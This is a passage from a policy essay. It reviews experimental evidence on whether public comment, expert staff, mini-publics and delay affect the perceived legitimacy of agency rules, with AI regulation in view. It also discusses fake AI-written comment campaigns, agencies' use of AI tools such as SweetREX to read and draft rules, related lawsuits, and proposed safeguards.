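| Version | Loans | Truckers | Power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.23 |
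| Public comment | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Presidential control | −0.27 | −0.04 | +0.16 |

The gains from expert staff were statistically significant for all three agencies, but the gains from public comment were not significant for any of them. When Feinstein combined the agencies and allowed for the differences between them, the effect of comment was at about the usual threshold for significance. The gains from expert staff and comment never differed by more than about 0.1 points, so these results don't show that people prefer experts to public comment.

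Participants understood that the agency had listened to the public during the comment period, but this made little difference to how legitimate they considered the trucking rule. In a check using that rule, people who read about comments rated the public's opportunities to take part more than three points higher than other participants. Perceived legitimacy for the same rule rose by only 0.11.

Even that small gain may come from the agency explaining itself rather than from the comments. The versions about comments and experts both mentioned that the agency had published a report explaining its decision. In Stiglitz's experiments on reason-giving, people judged a decision fairer and more honest when the decision-maker had to explain it. An agency that skips comments but explains itself well might therefore keep some of the benefit.

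The results give little support to the Supreme Court's view that presidential control makes agencies legitimate in the public's eyes. Feinstein checked whether the reactions of each president's supporters and opponents were cancelling out. Trump voters saw a decision as more legitimate when President Trump had been involved. No other combination of voter and president had a detectable effect, including Biden voters judging decisions that President Biden had directed. This weakens the prediction that voters will find an AI rule more acceptable because it came from the White House. It doesn't refute the constitutional argument, which is about who should control the executive branch rather than who is popular.

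*Procedural Fairness and the Legitimacy of Agency Rulemaking* (Ruder and Woods, 2020) reports a survey experiment in which people thought rulemaking was fairer when it was more open and gave citizens more chance to take part. But whether an agency had avoided procedure affected its perceived legitimacy more than whether it had used it, and legitimacy also varied by policy area. People seem to give an agency little credit for holding a comment period but would object if it removed one.

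### How long people will wait

Bagley had suggested that people may value a prompt agency more than a procedurally careful one. Feinstein and Walters tested this with another 1,800 people, who each chose six times between two ways of making the pilot rule. Each option randomly combined four features: who wrote the draft, whether the FAA took comments, whether it had a public advocate, and how many months the process would add. The delays ranged from 4 to 102 months and were based on real FAA rules, whose median is 25 months.

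If a feature made no difference, people would choose options containing it about half the time.

| Feature | Share of the time people chose options with it |
|---|---|
| Draft by FAA staff alone | 40.3% |
| Draft by a mini-public | 48.0% |
| Draft by deliberating stakeholders | 61.5% |
| No comments | 38.6% |
| Plain comment | 51.5% |
| Balanced comment | 59.9% |
| No public advocate | 46.9% |
| Public advocate | 53.1% |
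| 4 months' delay | 56.8% |
| 9 months | 55.9% |
| 12 months | 56.0% |
| 18 months | 55.0% |
| 25 months | 49.6% |
| 51 months | 40.7% |
| 102 months | 35.3% |

People hardly distinguished between waits of 4 and 18 months, but by 25 months delay had begun to count against an option. The percentages are all in the same units, so the effects of delay and participation can be roughly compared. Replacing FAA staff with a mini-public adds 7.7 points, and waiting 25 months instead of 4 subtracts 7.2. This suggests that these participants would accept a wait of about two years for a mini-public, but not much more.

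Feinstein and Walters calculated these break-even points more carefully. Each compares a slow process that has the feature with a four-month process that lacks it.

| Mechanism | Delay that cancels the preference for it |
|---|---|
| Mini-public | About 25 months |
| Public advocate | About 25 months |
| Plain comment | About 51 months |
| Stakeholder deliberation | Between 51 and 102 months |
| Balanced comment | More than 102 months; about 51 among Trump voters |

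These central estimates have fairly wide margins of error, but the 270-day timetable for the AI reporting rule falls well inside the period in which participants barely noticed delay. Bagley was right that delay reduces support for an agency, but support seems to start falling later than it would have to for his argument to hold.

It is very easy to be patient about the pilot rule, however. While the FAA deliberates, pilots go on retiring at 65, and nobody told participants that anything bad would happen in the meantime. Participants also lost nothing by waiting four years. People might be much less patient if they read that a dangerous AI model would stay on the market during the comment period, or that a useful one would stay off it. The results are good evidence that people don't value speed for its own sake, but they give little reason to think the public would give an AI regulator four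 years.

Plain comment hardly moved the ratings in the first study but added 13 points in the second. Feinstein and Walters suggest that responsiveness may matter more to people when they compare processes side by side. The wording could also explain the difference. The control group in the first study read nothing about comments, while some options in the second stated that the FAA "does not accept comments" from outsiders. Participants may have rated those options lower because of the refusal, as Ruder and Woods would predict.

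If so, an agency loses little support by quietly omitting a comment period and more by openly refusing comments. President Trump's declaration that comment was "unnecessary" for the showerhead repeal was an explicit refusal. An interim final rule that invites comments looks much less like a refusal, even though the agency has already acted.

### Accepting the process without accepting the decision

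The results so far do not show that procedure leads people to accept a decision they oppose. Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, measured this separately. They showed 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 leaders of food, packaging and hospitality companies a newspaper article about a fictitious European rule requiring organic packaging for all food. The rule would help the environment but raise costs for companies and prices for shoppers. The article's five versions differed in whom the agency had consulted.

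Participants rated both the agency's procedure and its decision. The table shows their acceptance of the procedure on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of consumer groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anyone, through an open public consultation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee of business and consumer groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |

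Citizens thought consulting only business was no better than consulting nobody. They preferred a balanced committee to an open consultation, though Beyers and Arras had expected the reverse. Company leaders also scored the balanced committee highest, but there were so few of them that its lead over the business-only committee may be due to chance.

None of this affected acceptance of the packaging rule. Among citizens, acceptance was 0.71 whether the agency had consulted nobody or the balanced committee. Among company leaders, it was 0.60 with no consultation and 0.61 with the balanced committee. Feinstein and Walters cite this experiment as showing that participation improves acceptance of both the process and the decision, but consultation directly improved only acceptance of the process.

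Beyers and Arras do find an indirect link. Citizens who approved of the procedure were more likely to accept the rule, especially those on the political right, who tended to dislike regulation. They conclude that a good procedure can make an unwelcome decision easier to accept.

That conclusion looks too hopeful. The experiment randomized only which article people read, so approval of the procedure may partly reflect people's existing views, since someone who likes a rule may be inclined to think well of how officials made it. Moving from the lowest to the highest approval of the procedure was associated with a 0.51 rise in acceptance of the rule. The balanced committee raised approval of the procedure by 0.17, so if approval caused acceptance, acceptance should have risen by roughly 0.09. It didn't rise at all, though the experiment was large enough that a rise of that size should have been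 visible. The influence probably runs mostly from liking the rule to approving of the procedure.

The strongest challenge to procedural justice theory makes a similar point. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) accept central parts of the theory, including that people care about fair treatment. But they find that liking the outcome is by far the main influence on whether people accept a decision, and they think democratic governments can achieve little by changing the procedure. Feinstein describes some of this evidence as coming from decisions by local school administrators in Europe, and contrasts it with an Australian experiment in which fair procedure did make a local transit project seem more legitimate.

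Feinstein's results also show how much the outcome matters. Participants who read the control version gave the loan and trucking rules legitimacy scores of about 5.5, but gave the decision to let power plants pollute more a score of 3.4. Both Biden and Trump voters rated it lower. Feinstein suggests that the policy was unpopular, since in one poll 80 per cent of Americans wanted tougher limits on power plants' carbon emissions. The two-point gap is about 15 times the gain from adding a comment period to the power plant decision. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the agencies and subjects rather than dislike of the policy. But participants rated the decision's legitimacy separately from their support for it, so even their view of legitimacy seems to have depended heavily on the result.

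Several European studies that Feinstein and Walters review found more benefit from procedure. Werner and Marien found that a participatory process improved perceived legitimacy just as much when people disliked the outcome as when they liked it, and Brummel and de Blok found gains among expected losers as well as winners. These findings are compatible with those of Esaiasson and colleagues, because a fair process can make losers slightly less unhappy and still leave them much unhappier than winners.

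The small effect may still be worth having for an official. No AI rule can please both a developer that wants no limits and a campaigner who wants a ban, and the procedure is one of the few things the official can improve for both. But a consultation usually won't turn opponents into supporters.

### Who takes part, and whether officials listen

The Belgian citizens' dislike of a business-only committee is part of a wider pattern. Rasmussen and Reher (2022) found that decision-making loses legitimacy when some kinds of interest group are much more involved than others. Adopting the policy that the under-represented groups wanted did not make up for the loss, and the loss was even greater when the policy favoured the groups that had dominated. The European Commission mainly invited businesses to its "reality check" meetings on the AI Act, so a good result would not have fully repaired the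 damage to legitimacy.

Mini-publics are supposed to solve the problem by choosing members at random. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* asked 1,308 people in Ireland about a decision on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Telling them that a mini-public was involved made the process seem considerably more legitimate, by up to 60 per cent of a standard deviation. But even a slightly unrepresentative membership reduced the gain substantially, and a larger bias removed it. Real mini-publics are small, and many people decline the invitation, so some bias is hard to avoid. A panel on AI that attracted mostly people already interested in the subject could easily lose this gain in legitimacy.

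People may also like the idea of a mini-public more than an actual one. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics*, Már and Gastil (2021) studied the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of citizens examines a ballot measure and reports to other voters. According to Feinstein and Walters, voters in the three US states studied largely regarded the panels as untrustworthy. In a Finnish experiment by Henrik Serup Christensen, people turned against processes that would require participants to attend more than five meetings.

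Asking a mini-public for advice can also backfire. Van Dijk and Lefevere, whose work Feinstein and Walters summarise, found that support suffers when the government departs from the recommendation. Germann and two colleagues (2022) found that the gains in legitimacy can vanish. Goovaerts and colleagues found that the government can partly remedy this by explaining why it disagrees. Ministers who have already decided what to do about AI might do better not to convene a mini-public than to convene one and ignore it.

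Esaiasson and colleagues combined a survey experiment with a study of a real decision. Their results suggest that politicians gain more from listening and explaining than from adopting the majority's view, provided people believe the politicians paid attention. People on the losing side found this very hard to believe. Written answers to comments could therefore improve how onlookers see an AI agency while doing little to win over the losing side, whose acceptance the agency needs most.

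An older experiment suggests that comments can still be useful after an agency has acted, despite what the findings above might imply. In 1990 Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found that people thought a decision fairer if they could speak about it, even when they spoke only after it had been made. This fits Lind and Tyler's account of voice as a sign of standing, and it gives some support to interim final rules.

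An ignored mini-public may do more harm than a late comment period because it raises expectations. Its members spend days reaching a recommendation, and the public can see the government reject it. Someone who comments on a rule already in force has less reason to expect a change. This explanation is tentative because there is little evidence about what happens after a decision. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) point out in *It's Not Over When It's Over* that researchers have mostly studied the arrangements that precede a decision.

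### From pilots and packaging to AI

None of these experiments was about AI. The closest may be a Cornell University study of whether companies should label genetically modified food, another technology that people distrust and few understand well. According to Hayes (2016), consumers supported a labelling decision more when they believed that the company had considered the public's input. This gives some support to the idea that consultation might help with AI, although people may want different things from a regulator than from a food company.

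The gains Feinstein found from public comment were similar for loans, trucks and power plants, and the gain for pilots was about the same size. A reasonable guess for an ordinary comment period on an AI rule is therefore a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 points out of seven. It is only a guess, because Ruder and Woods found that the effect of procedure depends on the policy area.

The samples probably make procedure look more important than it is. Both sets of American experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to answer surveys, and more than 60 per cent of the participants had a degree. The Belgian citizens had also volunteered for a survey panel. Feinstein excluded people who failed attention tests, which left participants who were paying more attention to regulation than the general public does. When he put back those who had missed an instruction hidden in the text,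 more of the results became indistinguishable from zero.

The more serious problem is that participants learned how an agency had decided because a researcher told them. Very few people know whether the Bureau of Industry and Security took comments before it restricted chip exports, and a comment period can't change their opinion of the rule if they don't know it happened.

Feinstein and Walters reply that their second study drew attention to delay as well as participation, so it did not present only the benefits, and that people do find out about procedure when a decision affects them. The dispute over the Digital Gateway's advertisements supports the second point. That point is much weaker for a threshold of 10^26 operations, which no ordinary person will ever encounter. Procedure is therefore likely to matter more to public acceptance of data centres than to public acceptance of rules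 on training.

AI is also more political than the retirement age of pilots. Participants in the retirement-age experiments read nothing about the president, and Feinstein and Walters accept that the agreement between Trump and Harris voters might not hold in a more charged dispute. In Feinstein's earlier experiments, voters on each side rated a decision lower if the other side's president had been in office. Since presidents have set much of American AI policy themselves, that reaction could easily outweigh a gain of 0.15 points from a comment period.

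A rule on AI training mainly binds companies, and opinion surveys can't show whether a company will obey. The study of Belgian company leaders is the closest match, but only about 4 per cent of those invited took part, and consultation made them no more willing to accept the packaging rule. A field experiment is more suitable. Edmund Malesky and Markus Taussig ran one with firms in Vietnam to test whether taking part in regulation affects compliance as well as opinion. An AI regulator could do something similar by inviting a random selection of smaller developers to help draft a reporting form, then comparing how fully the invited and uninvited developers filled it in. There are too few frontier developers for this kind of experiment.

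Researchers could test the public's reaction to AI rules more easily. They could ask participants whether they wanted a strict or a lenient rule, then assign the outcome at random, so that some got what they wanted and others didn't. Some participants would read that the agency took comments, some that it said nothing about comments, and some that it refused them because a model posed an immediate danger. The researchers could ask the same people again a month later, since Feinstein and Walters acknowledge that they don't know how long their effects last. If an agency loses support because it openly refuses comments, citing a believable emergency should restore some of it.

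## AI-written comments and AI-read comments

In the experiments on comment periods, people wrote the comments and officials read them. Neither could be safely assumed even in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission considered repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. According to *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), the net neutrality proposals drew more than 20 million comments, largely because of a bot-farm scheme. This was five years before ChatGPT was released, so faking public opinion on that scale did not require a chatbot.

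Language models make fake comments more varied. Staff can spot a form letter that arrives 10,000 times and answer it once, but this is harder when a model has worded each copy differently. Models can also imitate expertise. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, universities and civil society groups cited sources more heavily than businesses did, but a chatbot can now add a page of citations to anyone's letter, so length and footnotes no longer show that the writer did the research.

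### Letters from people who never wrote them

The best-documented recent case is a June 2025 vote on gas heaters in Southern California, though it is still unclear whether anyone used AI in it. The South Coast Air Quality Management District had proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, which it estimated would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. It normally gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails against this proposal through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The board rejected the rules seven to five, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times story.

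*Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (Takemura) reports that CiviClick's founder has since denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers it to clients. The emails were suspicious in any case. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and five replied, of whom two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. That is too few to judge the rest, especially since people surprised by the question may have been more likely to answer.

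The emails' effect on the vote is also hard to determine. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced it, but almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalties on gas appliances. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules (*California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026).

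Similar complaints have come from other places. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that officials received in their names. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that campaigns often use automation and AI to generate comments on energy projects.

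In the California and North Carolina cases, the evidence of false identity is much stronger than the evidence of AI use. False identity is also the more serious problem. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that uses AI to help people object to housing projects. Its users are real people who do object, and officials have no more reason to ignore their letters than letters drafted by a lawyer. But the service automatically sends the same objection to every project under review, so officials learn very little from it about any particular project.

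Fake comments probably threaten local decisions more than federal rules. The APA requires agencies to consider what commenters say, but not how many people wrote in. A county supervisor voting on a data centre has to think about re-election, so 20,000 angry emails matter even if they all make the same point.

Federal comment totals still affect the news, and until recently anyone could inflate them without writing extra comments. The form on regulations.gov, the government's main comment website, asked how many people a comment represented and accepted any number up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test on one docket in which the displayed count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules when the true number was about 164,000.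 The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question in September 2026.

### Software that sorts comments

Agencies have a problem with the volume of comments. Published comments on rules on regulations.gov averaged about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Marcum and Paine attribute the growth to a small number of dockets with very large, organised responses.

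The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The Department of Transportation uses agentic AI, which can carry out several steps of a task by itself, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

Grouping comments by argument is much more useful than measuring their sentiment. A court will ask whether the agency answered the significant points, not how many people were unhappy, and fake campaigns distort tallies of opinion. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* recommends this grouping, along with flagging near-duplicates and disclosing how much weight the software gives to each kind of comment.

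### SweetREX and the twelve-minute comment review

SweetREX does much more than sort comments. Christopher Sweet, a third-year economics undergraduate, created it for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, which pitched it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). It runs mainly on Google's Gemini model. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a reviewer guide with slides, sets out the process:

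1. The tool checks whether a statute requires each section of a regulation, and recommends what to delete. Deletion is the default.
2. Staff review its recommendations in a spreadsheet. They need three or four sentences to justify keeping a section it would delete, but only about one to delete a section it would keep.
3. The tool drafts a proposed rule and, at the same time, a direct final rule that would skip the proposal.
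4. After the comment period, it groups the comments into arguments, and staff choose which arguments belong in the final rule.
5. It emails them a draft of the final rule within minutes.

According to the slides, each section takes an average of 30 hours of work without the tool and 1.2 hours with it. Analysing and answering the comments takes 12 minutes of the 1.2 hours. The tool also makes policy judgements, because one of its nine criteria is whether a regulation's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits.

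Accounts differ on how much agencies have used SweetREX. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, write that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations and reportedly to write all the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes AI in rulemaking, thinks it is unclear whether anyone deployed it, and HUD has not commented. DOGE wanted to repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026, but a writer on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog found that the expected wave of repeals had not appeared. The White House budget office has since rolled out a related SweetREX program, according to Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group.

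The Department of Transportation has also planned to draft rules with Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting, "We want good enough," according to notes seen by ProPublica. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. A staff member recalled a presenter calling most of the text in the preambles to rules "word salad" that Gemini could write (Undark, 2026, republishing ProPublica's story). Judges read the preamble most closely because it is where an agency answers comments and gives its reasons.

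### Where a lawsuit would start

Suppose the Commerce Department receives 100,000 comments on its AI reporting rule, and one points out that a developer could avoid reporting by splitting a large training run in two. The department has to notice that comment. If software labels it "opposed" and nobody reads it, the department won't answer it in the final rule. An opponent's lawyers can now search the same docket with their own software, so they are more likely to find what the department missed.

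Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, an agency can lose solely because it failed to answer a significant comment. In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked an Education Department survey in 17 states partly because the department had not adequately addressed the comments, according to Law360's *States Get Injunction Against Department Of Education Data Reporting Rule* (2026). A court would probably treat a comment missed by software the same way as one missed by a lawyer.

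The department must also consider the comment, not just reply to it. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines an agency that uses AI to summarise the comments and write the answers. The agency might look unusually responsive even if nobody there had read the best comments in full. Officials who draft a rebuttal themselves sometimes discover that the critic is right. They will learn much less if they tell a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". If that prompt came out in a lawsuit, it would be strong evidence of a closed mind.

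Finally, the department must give its own reasons. Goodwin and Salem argue that if a model relies on a factor Congress did not intend, such as a prejudice in its training data, the agency has unknowingly relied on it too. They add that agencies mostly buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial products, which give them little power to demand information about how a developer trained its model.

This argument goes too far as a general objection. Courts can't observe an official's reasoning directly either, and they generally judge the written explanation. If an official checks a model's draft against the evidence and adopts it, the reasons are the agency's. The argument is much stronger when the agency relies on the output itself as its reason. If the department dropped a reporting duty because SweetREX classified it as too costly, and no official could explain that classification, the department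 would have very little reasoning to defend.

### Suits for records, but no ruling on the merits

Outsiders can't challenge an agency's use of AI if they don't know about it. Student Defense, a legal group that represents students, has therefore sued the Education Department under the Freedom of Information Act. Student Defense's *Oversight of the use of AI in Federal Rulemaking* lists a September 2025 suit about rules on student loan forgiveness and a broader one filed on 2 October. In the October complaint, Student Defense (2025) cited reports that agencies "may use" AI to review and answer comments, but these reports don't prove that the Education Department did so.

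Student Defense (2026) sued again on 4 June because the department had not answered five newer requests, two of them about rulemaking. Democracy Forward has similarly sued four agencies, including HUD, to obtain their AI inputs, outputs and staff instructions.

These suits seek documents and do not ask a court to cancel a rule. No court appears to have decided whether an agency may let AI read comments for it. People can also ask the agency about this in a comment. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog reported that Governing for Impact, a policy group, did so when the government's personnel office proposed a rule on civil servants. The agency would have to respond if a court considered the question significant.

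### What the agencies gain

Defenders of these tools can fairly point out that agencies already have to prioritise when they receive hundreds of thousands of comments, and that a tired reader may miss a good one. Software can look at every comment. The National Academy of Public Administration also expects AI to help agencies find fake comments and lower the risk that courts overturn their rules.

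This argument is strong for huge dockets, but most dockets are small. The AI Diffusion Rule drew 67 comments. At five minutes per comment, seven people could read all 13,698 comments collected by Tran and colleagues, and would finish in about a month. Faster reading also would not shorten the reporting rule's 270-day timetable, which sets aside no time for reading comments.

If software did greatly reduce the work of answering comments, Bagley would lose part of his argument for cutting procedure. Aida fears that agencies would then keep every step while learning less from each. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, similarly expects agencies to produce better-looking justifications but not better decisions unless their incentives change.

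### Which safeguards anyone has tested

The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* summarises proposals by Lucas Thevenard of George Washington University, who wants people to review the software's work, agencies to publish their prompts and methods, and audits to take place regularly. Participants in a roundtable described in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Discussing Applications of Generative AI to Rule Development and Evaluation* said AI could sort comments but people should judge their substance.

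Human review of an AI's work helps only if it is easier than redoing it. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, doubts that this always holds for summaries of comments, because an official may have to read the whole docket to know what a summary left out. He suggests running the software on past dockets and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis, or checking its output against comments that staff have independently identified as significant.

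An agency could test whether its software misses significant comments by adding 50 invented objections to a private copy of the docket and counting how many the software reports. Even if it found all 50, it might still be missing about 6 per cent of such comments, so staff would need to repeat the test with more objections. Reading a random sample of comments would be a poor substitute, because if 50 of 100,000 comments are significant, a random thousand has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them.

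| Safeguard | Experience so far |
|---|---|
| Human review of AI summaries | Widely recommended; no published trial in a real rulemaking that measures what reviewers catch |
| Published methods | The federal Head Start office posted code for its 2024 comment analysis; its effect on accuracy or trust is unknown |
| Audits against past dockets or known significant comments | Proposed |
| Contacting supposed commenters | Tried in Southern California, with five replies from 172 people |
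| Removing the self-reported headcount | In place on regulations.gov since September 2026 |

*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed rules, cites the Head Start code. Publishing code lets outsiders rerun an analysis and look for mistakes. The public copy of the SweetREX slides is less helpful because the prompts are missing. The slides mention more than 8,000 words of prompts, but that page is marked "Exemption 5", which protects internal government deliberations.

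H.R. 9643, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would have agencies adopt policies on computer-generated comments and would have mass comments labeled. The Southern California district is considering a secure portal. Identity checks would make it harder to comment under a stolen name, but they might also deter a whistleblower at an AI company, whose comment could be the most valuable in the docket.

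These safeguards mostly protect the information in comments, and reassuring the public is harder. A good objection is equally useful whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. But if Lind and Tyler are right that people value a hearing because it shows that officials take them seriously, commenters may find little reassurance in learning that only software read their comments. Balanced outreach should work better, because the agency chooses whom to approach and can speak to them directly. Researchers could test the effect of AI reading fairly cheaply by telling some participants that officials read every comment and others that AI did.
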